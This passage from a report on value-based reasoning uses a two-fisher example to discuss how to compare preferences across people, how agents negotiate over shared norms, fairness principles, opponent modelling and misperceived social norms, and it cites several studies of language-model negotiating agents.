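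One possible solution is to require rational observers to agree with each person about that person's own life. But observers could still disagree about whether Olga's life is better than Neil's. If one dissenting observer is enough to make two lives incomparable, hardly any two people's lives can be compared. Requiring observers to agree about everything avoids this, but then a rational preference is one that matches the facts about who is better off, and those facts are supposed to come from rational preferences.

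Matthew Adler defends a revised version of Harsanyi's idea in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*. According to Greaves and Lederman, he treats a comparison between two people's lives as a judgement about which is better, not as a preference. They object that this abandons the attempt to base comparisons on preferences. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants. Alice could accept the objection and still judge which life is better. Broome would do the same, since he thinks people can compare lives, but not on the basis of preferences alone.

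### How much a point on Bob's scale is worth

Both Hare and Harsanyi need to add up different people's preferences. Montes's achievement scores for the two fishers show how much the result depends on the scale.

| Rule | Alice | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's scores × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.19 | **0.76** | 0.63 |
| Announcement | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0.13 | **0.74** |

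Multiplying Bob's scores by 0.3 preserves his ranking of the rules and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The new scores describe the same preferences in a different unit, so his preferences can't show which of the last two columns is right. The shared range from −1 to 1 doesn't show which is right either.

The multiplier also has the same effect as Alice caring 30% as much about Bob as about herself. If she says that his points are worth less than hers, she may be correcting the scale, or she may be favouring herself and calling it a correction.

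Alice may not need an exact exchange rate between her points and Bob's. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a model in which some comparisons hold and others remain open. The race is the better choice whenever a point of Bob's is worth more than about 0.4 of one of Alice's, the same threshold as in the calculation with orientation angles. She can therefore choose the race even if she is confident only that a point of his is worth between half and twice as much as one of hers.

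Adding people's scores requires only that the units match. Other principles also require comparable levels, meaning facts about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman illustrate the difference with two examples. Saying that Queen Victoria was better off than the average Roman slave compares levels, while saying that the gap between them was larger than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream compares units. Suppose Alice wants the rule under which the worse-off fisher does best. On the published scores she picks the race, where the lower score is 0.19. If each of Bob's scores were 1.5 points higher, she would pick the announcement rule, where the lower score would be 0.63. The sums would all rise by 1.5, so adding would still rank the rules in the same order.

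Greaves and Lederman mention two other ways to get comparisons from preferences. One uses only each option's position in each person's ranking. If the worst rule gets 1 point and the best gets 3, the race gets 2 from Alice and 3 from Bob, and wins with 5 points against 4 for the announcement rule and 3 for the default. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add two versions of the announcement rule with fees payable to the harbourmaster, one leaving Alice with 9 fish and Bob with 3, the other leaving them with 8 and 1. Both fishers prefer the original announcement rule to these versions, but Alice ranks them above the race and Bob ranks them last, so the original announcement rule now beats the race by 8 points to 7. The second way is to treat it as a basic fact that one person wants something more than another does, as when people say that one child wants the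 ice cream more. This fits ordinary speech, but it gives Alice no way to measure the difference.

### Scanlon: standpoints in place of individuals

In *Preference and urgency*, T. M. Scanlon (1975) doubts that the strength of a person's preference determines the strength of their claim. He distinguishes subjective standards, which compare people's claims only by their own preferences, from objective ones. Someone might be willing to give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as his claim to help getting food would be. Scanlon thought people in fact use objective standards, though he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

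His later book, *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), turns this into a theory of right and wrong called contractualism. In this theory, people look for principles that none of them could reasonably reject, and an act is wrong if they could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Alice can reasonably reject a principle if her objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative.

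The objections have to rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons. According to *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020), these are reasons people have because of their situation, described in general terms. Such a reason can exist even if only a few people in that situation have grounds to complain. Alice therefore has to consider what it is like to be the fisher who never announces. He always gets the poorer spot, and he can object to this whether or not he cares about beating her. A daily coin toss would remove the objection, and Alice would lose only a permanent privilege, so Bob can probably reject the rule that always makes her the announcer. She can conclude this without knowing how he ranks his values.

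This creates a puzzle about people who lack the usual reason. In Scanlon's example, a mother promises her daughter a sewing machine that the daughter doesn't want but is too polite to refuse. Scanlon thinks that once the mother learns this, the daughter can't insist on getting it. *Generic Moral Grounding* argues instead that the mother is bound until her daughter releases her. It bases this on a generic interest, which everyone in a position has because of what people in that position typically care about, even if they themselves don't. Respecting that interest means leaving the decision to the daughter. On this view, even if Alice correctly estimates that Bob doesn't care about his spot, she can't take it without asking.

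Critics also complain that the theory's verdicts depend entirely on what counts as "reasonably" rejecting a principle. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, imagines settlers who divide land fairly for ranching and then find oil under some of the ranches. The owners of those ranches want to keep the oil, and the others want equal shares. Deciding which side can reasonably reject the other's principle seems to require already knowing who is entitled to the oil.

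In *Saving Scanlon*, Ridge (2001) replies that reasonable rejection would add nothing only if the grounds for rejecting a principle could be the same for everyone, whereas in Scanlon's theory they are tied to the person who objects. The test therefore excludes appeals to what would be best from no particular person's point of view. It still doesn't determine who gets the oil in the settlers' dispute, since both sides object on their own behalf.

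Gibbard points out that someone might, for the bears' sake, reject any code that allows bear-baiting. He argues that to keep such objections out of the morality of what people owe each other, Scanlon needs to count only objections that people make on their own behalf. If Bob's main objection to a rule is that it would harm seals, Scanlon's test can't count it, even though it comes from one of Bob's deepest values.

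Adams (2001) raises the further problem that two or more complete sets of principles might be reasonable. If adopting one means rejecting the others, there may be no set that nobody can reasonably reject.

### Gaus and Muldoon: rules that everyone prefers to none

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus makes people's actual standards central again. Each person uses her own standards to rank the proposed rules and the option of having no moral rule on the matter. A rule is eligible only if everyone ranks it above having none.

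If the fishers' default counts as having no rule, then on Montes's totals the announcement rule is eligible, because both fishers rank it above the default, and the race is ineligible, because both rank it below. If only achievement counts, the race is eligible and the announcement rule isn't. If achievement counts double for Bob and his other values stay as they were, neither rule is eligible. These results stay the same if Alice multiplies Bob's scores by 0.3, because Gaus's method never compares one fisher's scores with the other's. The method therefore avoids the problem of scales, but it requires Alice to get Bob's ordering right, which Scanlon's test didn't.

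One objection is that a single person with unusual values could block every rule. Gaus can reply that people compare a rule with having no rule, not with their favourite, so anyone who needs some rule will veto few of them. He also counts only standards that others can recognise as relevant to a moral rule. But the first reply makes a second objection stronger. If Bob dreads fights, he will rank almost any rule above having none, even one that leaves him very little.

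Gaus discards any eligible rule that everyone ranks below another eligible rule, and expects social life to settle on one of the rest. Once others follow that rule, each person has reason to follow it too, since by her own standards it is better than having no rule. Several rules may pass, which might be a problem for Scanlon but isn't for Gaus, because he isn't looking for the single best one. The drawback is that the choice among them depends on history, so Alice may end up as the announcer because her family got to the harbour first.

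In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016), Ryan Muldoon questions whether people are ranking the same things. He uses "perspective" to mean the categories in which a person sees a situation before evaluating it. (Elsewhere in this report, the word means the agent whose beliefs and values Alice is using.) For example, a biologist might see a single spawning ground in a stretch of water where Alice sees two fishing spots, one better than the other. Replacing Alice's value ordering with the biologist's wouldn't reveal this difference, because the options would still be Alice's.

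Muldoon sees such differences as both useful and troublesome. If Bob cares about the spot and the biologist about the spawning season, a rule that closes the water for a month may take little from him and give her most of what she wants. But people who divide up the world differently may agree on the wording of a rule and later find that they understood it differently. Muldoon requires only that they reach an agreement each can accept from their own perspective, even if their reasons differ, and that they revise it as they learn. Whether that is enough probably depends on how often ambiguous cases arise.

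### Mistaken and cruel values

Most theories that give weight to a person's preferences first correct for factual errors. Greaves and Lederman use the example of Ahmed, who wants to leave home at six because he believes he would otherwise miss his train. If leaving at half past six would be early enough, leaving at six isn't better for him. Similarly, Bob thinks the race rule is fairer than it is because he overlooks Alice's travel costs. Alice should use his mistaken belief to predict his vote, but to give his values weight, she should use the score he would give the rule if he knew about those costs.

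Cruel preferences are a harder case because they needn't involve a factual error. Hare's argument counts a sadist's preference at full strength. If a victim's wish not to be hurt has a strength of 100, and thirty spectators each want to see the victim hurt with a strength of 4, the total favours the spectators by 20. Defenders of counting every preference reply that in real life the victim's suffering is much greater than in this example, and that the spectators could enjoy something else. These replies make the bad result unlikely but don't explain why pleasure in cruelty should count at all.

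In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1982), Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards Bob doesn't require anyone to help him satisfy his ill will towards others. This is a better answer than letting the sum of everyone's preferences decide, though it relies on a moral judgement that Hare had hoped to avoid.

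The exclusion could decide the fishers' case. Bob's wish to finish ahead of Alice looks like envy. If she instead counts his catch and weighs it equally with hers, her favourite, the announcement rule, now wins because it gives them the larger combined catch.

Alice should be suspicious of that result, because she benefits from calling his objection envy. It may be a complaint about fairness, since she is always the announcer. She could test this by offering him a choice between 7 fish each, and 6 for him and 4 for her. If he takes the equal split, he probably wasn't objecting to her doing well. If he gives up a fish to stay ahead, she has some reason to leave his rivalry out when she judges which rule is better, but she still has to include it when she predicts whether he will accept the rule or keep to it.

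## Negotiating a set of norms between agents with different values

Alice can't establish a fishing rule by herself. However much weight she gives Bob's values, she needs him to accept and follow it, so they have to negotiate.

Negotiating over norms differs from negotiating over goods, partly because a norm can't be divided into shares. If Alice and Bob divide ten fish, Bob can decide what his share is worth to him without knowing what Alice will do with hers. The announcement rule, however, would bind both of them and anyone else who fishes there, even those who took no part in the talks. A norm's value also depends on how everyone behaves once it is in force, so the right to an announced spot is no use to Alice if Bob ignores it. It can depend on other norms too, since a fine achieves little unless someone has a reason to collect it. Negotiators may therefore have to compare whole normative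 systems, and ten optional norms can form 1,024 of them.

Montes presents value-based negotiation over norms as the main application of the thesis. The thesis supplies scores but no strategy for deciding what to offer, when to concede or when to accept. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, which sets out a research agenda rather than a tested method. They observe that automated negotiation has mostly dealt with prices and resources, and that nobody has worked out how to negotiate over ethical values that are uncertain and change over time. In a related paper, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents playing a board game write their own contracts through open-ended dialogue, instead of negotiating one number in a fixed contract.

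### From a list of rules to an offer

Most of the parts of a strategy already exist, and an agent could combine them as follows:

1. List the candidate normative systems.
2. Fix the disagreement outcome, which is what happens if the talks fail.
3. Score every candidate and the disagreement outcome, for itself and for the other agent.
4. Subtract each agent's score for the disagreement outcome, and drop any candidate that leaves either agent worse off.
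5. Propose one of the remaining candidates.
6. Use the reply to improve the estimate of the other agent's values, then return to step 3.

Autili and colleagues separate "hard ethics", the limits set by law and safety, from "soft" choices within those limits, which are open to negotiation. In their example, a drone monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but people can negotiate how much the drone may disturb wildlife to get better data, and the acceptable amount may change with the season.

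For the fishers, Montes takes the default rule as the disagreement outcome. The table shows how much each fisher's total score would change if another rule replaced the default. Bob's figures are again Alice's estimates. The last row adds a rule that isn't among Montes's three, the daily coin toss for the role of announcer.

| Rule | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −1.00 | −0.16 | (dropped) |
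| Announcement, always by Alice | 2.75 | 0.70 | 1.93 |
| Announcement, by coin toss | 2.00 | 2.07 | 4.14 |

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers choose the option with the largest product of gains. Multiplying avoids the problem of comparing the fishers' scales, because doubling all of Bob's scores would double every product and leave the order the same. Step 4 has to come first because the race makes both fishers worse off, but its two losses multiply to a positive 0.16.

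Only the announcement rule is left of Montes's three rules, so Alice proposes it. If Bob replies by suggesting the coin toss and the alternative is no agreement, she should accept, because she still gains 2.00. Compared with the announcement rule, the coin toss also has a larger product of the two agents' gains, a larger total gain and a larger gain for whoever gains less. Alice missed it only because it wasn't on her list.

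### What offers reveal

Bob's replies are evidence about his priorities. Suppose the fishers negotiate over three terms at once: who announces, the size of the fine for taking an announced spot, and how long the agreement lasts. A frequency-based opponent model assumes that people hold firm on the terms that matter most to them. If Bob makes five offers, he has four chances to change each term. Say he never changes who announces, changes the length once and changes the fine three times. A simple model would score each term by how often he left it unchanged, giving 1 for the announcer, 0.75 for the length and 0.25 for the fine, and then rescale these to weights of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12, which sum to 1.

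Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov proposed a Bayesian opponent model in 2008. It starts with several hypotheses about the other side's priorities and assumes that the other side opens with a demand close to its ideal, then concedes at a roughly known rate. A hypothesis becomes more probable when the other side's offers, valued according to the priorities in that hypothesis, are worth about as much to it as that rate predicts.

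For example, Alice may think it equally likely that Bob's weights on announcer, fine and length are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. His third offer gives him all he wants on the announcer and the length but only half of what he wants on the fine, so it is worth 0.9 to him under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second. If Alice expects his third offer to be worth 0.9 to him, and allows for a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, her probability for the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 88%. If she thinks he concedes faster and expects the offer to be worth 0.7, that probability falls to 12%. So she can't learn what Bob wants from his offers without assuming something about how he bargains, just as an observer can't learn a driver's values without assuming how the driver chooses.

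Both models estimate how much Bob cares about a term, but not why. If he insists on a coin toss, he may want equality or he may want to stop trailing Alice. To help tell which, she could offer to let him announce every day. If he prefers that to the coin toss, he is probably thinking of his own success.

Language models can use the messages as well as the offers to infer a partner's values, but their own stakes can bias their estimates. *Mind or Message?* (2026) ran 160 negotiations between language-model agents, then froze the transcripts and changed one factor at a time in 2,880 tests. Changing what an agent stood to gain shifted its estimate of its partner's preferences, even though nothing about the partner had changed. Changing the tone of the messages had much less effect. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but in 76.6% of deals they missed the one issue on which their interests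 matched perfectly. Alice might do better if a separate program, with no access to her preferences, estimated Bob's values.

Estimating a partner's preferences more accurately may not make an agent a better negotiator. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models on demonstrations that spelled out the partner's likely preferences and next action. Among the trained models, those that predicted the next action more accurately also negotiated better, but accuracy about preferences was hardly related to success. Predicting the next action may be enough for selling a car, where the buyer and seller never need to meet again. But Alice also has to know whether Bob will keep the rule after he agrees to it, which she can't learn by predicting his next offer.

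### Thinking about how the other side reads an offer

Bob can also learn about Alice from her offers. With second-order theory of mind, she can consider what he will conclude from an offer and choose it partly for what it reveals. If she gives way on the fine but not on the length of the agreement, he can learn that the length matters to her, and he may offer her the length she wants in exchange for something he wants.

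De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), in *Negotiating with other minds*, compared first- and second-order theory of mind in Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. Players start with incomplete information about each other. First-order theory of mind was of limited use to simulated agents, but second-order theory of mind helped them greatly because it let them reason about how to communicate their interests. People who negotiated with the agents also used second-order reasoning, without being told to, when the agent was capable of it.

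This result doesn't hold for every negotiation. In one-off rounds of the same game, where a player makes a single offer and can't later use what the other has learned, first-order reasoning alone brought large benefits. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) adds that the benefit of higher-order reasoning depends on how predictable the setting is. This is likely because an agent in a familiar setting can learn from experience which offers succeed, without thinking about anyone's mind. Fishers seldom negotiate the same rule twice, so Alice probably has more to gain from second-order reasoning than someone who haggles over the price of fish every morning.

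### Two ideas of a fair rule

Even if Alice's estimates are right and both fishers want a fair agreement, they may fail to reach one. Instead of tossing a coin, they could have Alice announce on any share of the days and Bob on the rest. On the scores used so far, a day when Alice announces gains her 2.75 over the default and Bob 0.70, while a day when Bob announces gains her 1.25 and him 3.44. Every split is eligible by Gaus's test, because both fishers prefer it to having no rule, but four well-known principles of fair bargaining lead to different splits.

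| Principle | What it maximises or equalises | Days in 100 on which Alice announces | The same, with Bob's scores × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The total gain | 0 | 100 |
| Nash | The product of the gains | 21 | 21 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The fraction each gets of the most they could gain | 41 | 41 |
| Egalitarian | The gain of whoever gains less | 52 | 0 |

The utilitarian principle gives Bob every day because the role is worth 2.74 to him and only 1.50 to Alice. This result depends on how their scales are compared, and the last column shows how much it can change when the comparison changes. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky results don't depend on that comparison, but they differ from each other.

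If Alice insists on 52 days and Bob on 21, they are left with the default rule, even though both would have gained from either number. With 21 days, Alice would have gained 1.57 and Bob 2.86, and with 52 days, each would have gained 2.02. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest example, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. B has the larger total, S is better for the worse-off player, and tossing a coin to decide which one they both choose gives the largest product of average payoffs. Each option follows from a reasonable principle, so two well-meaning players can still disagree about which to choose.

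Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and had them play together. In social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In games with several fair outcomes, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners who followed the same fairness principle, and much worse with partners who followed a different one. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

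The proposed remedy was an agent that accepts several principles. When its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another principle on its list. If so, it picks a principle from the list again. It punishes the partner only when no principle on the list explains the behaviour. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no principle. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Alice would accept either the Nash or the egalitarian split and Bob accepts only the Nash split, she ends up with 21 days instead of 52. Bob therefore has a reason to be stubborn, or to appear so, although two stubborn agents do worst of all.

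In the experiments, each agent also had full knowledge of the other's rewards. Alice has only an estimate of Bob's rewards, so she would find it harder to tell whether he has a different idea of fairness or is just asking for more.

### Power and misstated values

Montes points out that the agreed norms may favour some agents over others, depending on how the negotiation is set up and how much power each agent has. An agent's power depends partly on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the harbourmaster announces that the race rule will then apply. Alice would be 1.00 worse off under the race than under the default, and Bob only 0.16, so she now needs an agreement more than he does. Her share under the Nash split falls from 21 days to none, although neither fisher's values have changed. Whoever draws up the list of candidates also has power, as the missing coin toss showed.

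Bob can get a similar advantage by lying. If he convinces Alice that the default rule is worth 1 point more to him than it is, the Nash split gives her only 3 days. Claiming to care twice as much about everything wouldn't help him, because doubling all his scores doesn't change which split maximizes the Nash product. But under the utilitarian principle, Alice could get every day instead of none by doubling all the scores she reports.

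If both of them lie, they may lose the agreement. Suppose each overstates the value of the default rule by 2.5 points. Alice would then appear to benefit only if she announced on more than 83 days in 100, and Bob only if she announced on fewer than 35. No frequency would appear to benefit both, so they would go on fighting over fishing spots.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents could build trust by committing to values instead of revealing their utility functions or source code. A commitment to a value can cover situations that no contract mentions. If Bob commits to avoiding fights, Alice knows something about what he will do when they both arrive at a spot that nobody has announced. The proposal is untested, and the paper leaves open how to stop agents from claiming principles they don't hold.

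Agents who will negotiate many rules together may have less reason to lie about their values, because the same value can affect several rules. If Bob claims to hate contests in order to block the race rule, Alice can hold him to that claim when he later proposes a fishing competition. By contrast, someone who lies about how much he would pay for a boat doesn't have to keep up the lie after the sale. The prospect of later negotiations does little to deter an agent who plans to leave after the first rule is settled.

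### Replacing the negotiation with a formula

The fishers could avoid haggling by agreeing on a way to combine their values and letting a program choose the rule. Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed such a method in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022). The program finds the value system closest to everyone's own, and a parameter *p* determines how much the largest disagreements count. Suppose three fishers weight achievement at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. With *p* = 1, the program minimises the total distance, which gives the median, 0.3. With *p* = 2, it gives the average, 0.4. With a very large *p*, it minimises the greatest distance, which gives 0.45, halfway between the extremes.

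People can disagree about which *p* is fair, because *p* determines how far one person with unusual values can move the result. It also affects how much someone can gain by lying. If the third fisher claims a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.7, the median stays at 0.3, but the average rises to 0.5 and the midpoint to 0.6. With only two fishers, *p* = 1 doesn't select a single weight, because every weight between theirs has the same total distance from the two.

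*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia et al., 2018) starts from a value ordering that someone has already chosen and computes which compatible norms serve it best. This method suits a harbourmaster with a clear mandate. On Alice's scores, a harbourmaster who put power first would choose the default, and one who put any of Alice's other four values first would choose the announcement rule. On Bob's scores, a harbourmaster who put power first would choose the race. So even with an agreed ordering, someone has to decide whose groundings to use.

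Montes describes negotiation as another way of aggregating values, since the agents arrive with different priorities and leave with one set of rules. The main difference is that negotiated rules need each agent's consent. If achievement counts double for Bob, adding up the fishers' totals still favours the announcement rule, with 3.10 against 0.61 for the default. But Bob would be worse off under that rule than under the default, so in a negotiation he could refuse it. Negotiation protects anyone who is able to reject a deal, but people with little bargaining power get more protection from a formula, provided that they had some say in choosing it.

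### Rules that language-model agents make for themselves

Language-model agents sometimes create norms while negotiating over something else. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks but only one shared machine to run programs on. In each round, the agents requested a place in the queue, bid credits for it, exchanged private messages and voted on the order. The researchers told them to base their decisions mainly on the bids.

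Some agents added their own rules. One proposed settling ties by task number because everyone could apply that rule without further discussion, and another later cited it as established practice. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which some of these behaviours appeared, for four of the eight models tested.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
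| Trading favours over time | 19 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Forming a coalition | 14 | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| Making a rule for later rounds | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Letting the shortest job go first | 44 | 32 | 26 | 14 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, used familiar scheduling conventions but didn't invent lasting arrangements. When Kumar and colleagues limited GLM-5.3's memory to a single round, coalitions and traded favours between agents disappeared.

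Starting with more credits gave an agent more power, but this advantage sometimes faded as the agent spent them. A GLM-5.3 agent that started with 1,500 credits instead of 1,000 won first place in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, and in 11% once it had less than a third. With some other models the advantage lasted. Coalitions also gave agents power. In up to 6% of rounds, depending on the model, coalition members favoured each other over an outsider with a similar claim.

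The agents were negotiating for time on a machine, and the rules were by-products. Many of their arrangements broke down into bidding wars late in a run. Kumar and colleagues don't show that any agent evaluated a rule by another agent's values, and they haven't established whether the rules made the group better or worse off. Language models also classified the behaviours, so the percentages depend on how well the models recognised each one.

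Agreements between people also break down over time. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, describe an organisation as being in "value-norm equilibrium" when its norms match its members' values. They expect any such equilibrium to be temporary, because members come and go and their priorities change. The organisation can restore it by revising its norms, or members can reconsider their values. But an organisation that always revises its norms may end up following passing wishes, while one whose members never reconsider their values may need increasingly rigid or complicated rules.

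Ajmeri and colleagues want organisations to measure the mismatch and reopen the discussion when it grows too large, though nobody yet knows where to set that threshold. Members may obey a norm they dislike for fear of punishment, so counting breaches isn't enough. If Alice let Bob announce every day only because the harbourmaster threatened to impose the race, she might never break the rule but still demand new terms as soon as the threat was gone.

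## What misjudging another agent's values costs, and how to check an estimate

Alice opened with the announcement rule because she expected Bob to gain 0.70 from it over the default. That figure assumes that he cares equally about all five values. Suppose instead that he gives achievement a weight of *w* and each of his other values a weight of 1. On the scores she ascribes to him, his totals are then:

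- Default: −0.66 + 0.09*w*
- Race: −0.92 + 0.19*w*
- Announcement: 1.00 − 0.87*w*

Bob prefers the announcement rule when *w* is below about 1.73, the default when it is between 1.73 and 2.6, and the race when it is above 2.6. At *w* = 2, he turns down the announcement rule because it would leave him 0.26 worse off than the default. If the talks end there, Alice's mistake deprives them both of the daily coin toss, from which she would have gained 2.00 and he 1.98.

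For Bob, the announcement rule scores worse than the default only on achievement. But Alice could estimate his weight on achievement correctly and still lose the agreement by overestimating his weight on another value. The rule appeals to him mainly because it prevents fights. With every other weight at 1, he would refuse it if his weight on benevolence were below about 0.31.

Assuming that Bob scores the rules exactly as she does would have been worse. She would then have expected him to gain 2.75, and trying different weights wouldn't have shown her that he might refuse. On her own scores, the announcement rule beats the default by 2.23 + 0.52*w*, which is positive however much weight *w* he gives achievement, so the one value that could make Bob refuse would have seemed to count in the rule's favour.

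### Where the errors come from

Alice can go wrong about Bob in at least five ways, and each tends to leave its own pattern in her predictions.

| Error | What Alice does | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Assumes that Bob wants what she wants | Her predictions for different people all resemble her own choices |
| Stereotype | Assumes that Bob wants what fishers like him usually want | She predicts the same for everyone in a group and misses its unusual members |
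| Wrong grounding | Misunderstands what a value means to Bob | No single set of weights fits all his choices |
| Wrong ordering | Misjudges how much Bob cares about each value | She predicts how he will rate a rule on each value, but not which rule he will choose |
| Wrong model of behaviour | Misreads how his values lead to his choices | Her estimate of his values changes when he is tired, hurried or badly informed |

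Another warning sign is an estimate that fits Bob's choice only if one value has an implausibly large weight. Alice should then first suspect the grounding, which is how she assumes he measures that value. Suppose she thinks Bob measures achievement by his own catch, and he chooses the race over the announcement rule. On the payoffs reconstructed from Montes's scores, he would choose the race only if achievement mattered more than about eight times as much to him as each of his other values. If he measures achievement by his lead over her, a weight of about 1.8 is enough.

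### Projection

In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated 33%. The psychologists called this the false consensus effect.

Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that such a difference need not be a mistake, because a student's own answer is evidence about how other students would answer. If she has no other information and considers every percentage equally likely, answering "yes" should raise her estimate from 50% to 67%, and answering "no" should lower it to 33%. The resulting gap of about 33 points is slightly larger than the 29 points in the experiment.

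People rely too much on their own answers when they have better evidence. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement reported in 1994 that people's own answers influenced their estimates more than another person's answer did. This bias persisted even when they knew that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. By Dawes's reasoning, a person's own answer should shift the estimate by only about 4 points in that case. So Alice can reasonably use her own values as a first guess about a stranger's, but after years of fishing beside Bob, she should hardly use them to estimate his.

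Software can project too, as the language-model agents in *Mind or Message?* did when their own stakes shifted their estimates of a partner's preferences.

Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski found in 1970 that some people project more than others. Their participants said whether they meant to cooperate or compete in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, played it, and judged their partner's intentions. Competitive players often took cooperative partners for competitors. Kelley and Stahelski argued that cooperative players start to defect in self-defence when they meet a competitor, who sees the defection but not his own part in causing it. Cooperators meet both cooperation and competition, so they learn that people differ.

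Not all later studies have found this asymmetry, and in some, cooperators also expected others to resemble them. But Alice can fall into the trap the explanation describes whichever type projects more. If she believes that Bob is out to beat her, she may race him every morning, and he may race back only because she does. More mornings like that will make her more confident in her estimate without making it more accurate. She could test her belief by giving way for a week and seeing whether he still hurries.

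### Misperceived norms

A whole group can misjudge its own members in a way that projection doesn't explain. In Saudi Arabia, the custom of guardianship typically gives husbands the final say on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, show that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. The researchers found this in Riyadh and in a national sample.

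They then told a random selection of the men how many others supported it. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though signing up was costly. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, Bursztyn and colleagues gave women the same kind of information during recruitment, and some switched away from a temporary job they could do at home.

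These men may have drawn the wrong conclusion from what they saw. When few wives work, most husbands seem to object, although many may be following a norm that they think the others want. If these men had been projecting their own views, they would have overestimated support.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh the same questions and largely replicated the underestimate. Three more questions, about how women's work affects the family, produced very different patterns. So a man who learns that others support women's work in general still doesn't know what they think about its effect on children, which may decide their view of a particular rule.

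Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar gap in a climate change survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published in 2024. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Because nobody had to pay, some respondents may have overstated their own willingness, in which case their doubts about others were partly justified. The Saudi experiment is stronger evidence because it also measured what people did.

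A broader review, *Misperceptions About Others* by Bursztyn and Yang (2022), analysed 434 perceptions that researchers had measured in the field, with more than a million observations. Misperceptions were widespread and much larger when they concerned people outside the respondent's own group. They also correlated with people's own attitudes, which is compatible with the Saudi result. If 85% of a harbour supports a rule, supporters might guess 65% and opponents 50%. Supporters guess higher because they project their own view, yet both guesses are too low.

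Bursztyn and Yang report that attempts to correct people's beliefs usually worked, but changed behaviour only sometimes, and often only in the short term. In its summary of their review, the Becker Friedman Institute suggests that correcting one belief may leave related ones intact. For example, someone who stops believing that immigrants steal may still believe that they "steal" jobs.

Misjudging other groups can also affect which norms people are willing to break. Beyond Conflict's *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025) describes research in which American Democrats and Republicans overestimated how much the other side disliked or dehumanised them, and how far apart the two sides were on key policies. Correcting these beliefs reduced support for political violence and anti-democratic norms. Beyond Conflict supported this research and promotes such corrections, so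 it is not a neutral judge of how well they work.

A secret ballot is the easiest way for a harbour's fishers to find out how many of them want a rule. Nobody would have to guess, or publicly oppose a norm that the others might support.

### When a small error about behaviour becomes a large one about values

Inferring Bob's values from his conduct requires a model of how he chooses, and any such model will be somewhat wrong. Even a small error can matter. Suppose the driver choosing between the city and the highway puts a weight of 0.36 on efficiency and 0.64 on sustainability. The logistic rule with a sensitivity of 1 predicts that he will take the highway on 60% of trips, but he has a slight habit of driving through the city, so he takes it on only 55%. However many trips she watches, an observer who doesn't know about the habit will infer a weight on efficiency of about 0.54 and wrongly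 conclude that he values efficiency more than sustainability.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how large such errors can get. They first showed that when actions vary continuously, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, but whose values the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They can do this for any assumed model and any set of observed actions. However, the hypothetical person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which is unlikely in practice.

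Their second result gives a limit under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. The limit is

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence

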